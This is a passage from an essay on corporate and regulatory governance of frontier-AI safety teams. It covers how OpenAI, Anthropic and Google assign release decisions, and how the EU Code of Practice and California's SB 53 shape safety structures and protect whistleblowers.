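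The case for early involvement looks stronger than before. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own employees may use it, which involves evaluators much earlier than a final check before launch would. But OpenAI described this rule as part of making Astra and similar models secure, so the attack on Hugging Face and the discovery of Astra's abilities may have led to it even without the merger. All of this happened within about two months, and there is no comparison case in which OpenAI had the accident but kept its safety teams separate.

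Swing theory and the case for early involvement both predicted that evaluators would keep their influence in the first months. Swing theory predicts that this influence will then fade until OpenAI separates the evaluators again, whereas defenders of early involvement should expect evaluators to still be stopping bad models in 2028. Resource dependence theory would predict that caution fades once regulators and investors stop asking questions, and Cyert and March would expect it to fade after a year without a serious incident. So the best time to look for lost influence at OpenAI is after such a year.

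Google's move may just be part of winding down DeepMind's separate administration. But a department whose main audience is outside the company could come to value the team for its reports and care less about whether engineers act on them. Decoupling theory predicts that the team will keep producing reports but change fewer models. Google could easily disprove this by describing a few cases where the team changed a model.

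### Who decides when the teams change

OpenAI's evaluators did not have the final say over launches before July 2026, so they could not have lost it in the merger. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or their appointee then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

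Outside authorities have strengthened the last of these checks, the safety committee. When OpenAI changed its corporate form in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee would belong to the nonprofit that controls the company, and it could halt a release even if the model met the company's own standards. The committee is the most durable structure in OpenAI's case, partly because an executive who reorganizes the safety teams cannot reorganize it, and partly because the attorneys general can take the company to court.

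But the committee meets only occasionally and depends on other people's tests. If a research executive decided which results to show OpenAI's directors, they could be as badly informed as Wells Fargo's were. It would help if the directors regularly met Jain and the leaders for each type of risk without Glaese or the chief executive present, but OpenAI has not said whether they do. The three dismissed researchers sent their letter to the oversight groups, evidently thinking someone there might listen.

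Anthropic gives much of the same authority to one person, its responsible scaling officer. Under the safety policy the company adopted in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive together approve decisions to train or release models. The officer also receives reports that the company has broken the policy and must tell the board about the serious ones. The post is defined by the policy and isn't tied to a team, so it remained in place in March 2026, when Anthropic regrouped the researchers who test models for dangerous abilities.

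Outsiders can identify a single officer more easily than a committee. But the arrangement depends heavily on who holds the post, and Jared Kaplan would have a stake in any dispute with the evaluators over a model he had helped build.

It is harder to tell who has this authority at Google. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities, listed councils that might review a risky model, including two in DeepMind. This made sense while DeepMind was a fairly separate laboratory. As Google absorbs DeepMind, it would have to explain which council now decides and whether that council still hears directly from the responsibility team.

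Jackson gives OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public. In Jackson's view, this objection applies to all these bodies. A better internal committee would not resolve it, because the company would still make the decision. The two most important laws on the subject so far affect how a company organizes itself but also leave that decision to the company.

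### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could harm society on a large scale. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

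Companies that follow the safety chapter must allocate responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the organization and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code does not insist on one structure, but it describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

1. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees the company's management of the risks.
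2. The executives who run research and product development own the risks that their work creates.
3. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
4. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the whole system works.

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. An executive responsible for both research and safety, as Glaese's title implies, could not fill the role in the third item, and neither could a chief science officer who helps run research. OpenAI and Anthropic may have given the role to someone else, or they may persuade regulators that another arrangement works equally well. The Code therefore makes it somewhat awkward to merge safety into research, but does not forbid it.

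California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less structure but more public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure compliance with it. They must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about it. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

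A company can satisfy this law with almost any organization chart. It could also write its framework so loosely that reorganizations never require an update. If it promises that "a cross-functional group" will review test results, it can keep that promise after dissolving every team below that group. OpenAI's changes in 2026 moved staff, managers and reporting lines, but did not necessarily change who makes recommendations to the chief executive.

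SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. They may report it to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who shares the same document with METR and the attorney general could be protected only for the disclosure to the attorney general. A company's own evaluators talk to groups like METR far more often than to prosecutors, so the law leaves their most routine contact with outsiders unprotected.

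Decoupling theory predicts that the two sets of rules will fail in different ways. The European presumption gives company lawyers a safe design to copy, so more developers will probably appoint a risk executive who does not run research. Edelman's work suggests that regulators may then treat the post as proof of good management. American banks that were legally required to add risk committees became no safer relative to their peers, and an AI company could similarly appoint an executive with little authority and few staff. To avoid this, Europe's AI Office would have to check what the executive has stopped or changed, as well as whether the company has appointed one.

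In California, the theory predicts that companies will write careful descriptions that commit them to very little. The penalty for false statements should discourage policy-practice decoupling, because a company that promises a test and skips it is breaking the law. The penalty does not address a promised test that the company runs but that measures the wrong thing. The law also creates a public record, so researchers can compare each version of a developer's framework with the reorganizations that journalists report. If a company keeps moving its safety staff but never changes the description of its governance, outsiders can probably learn little from the description about who checks the company's models.
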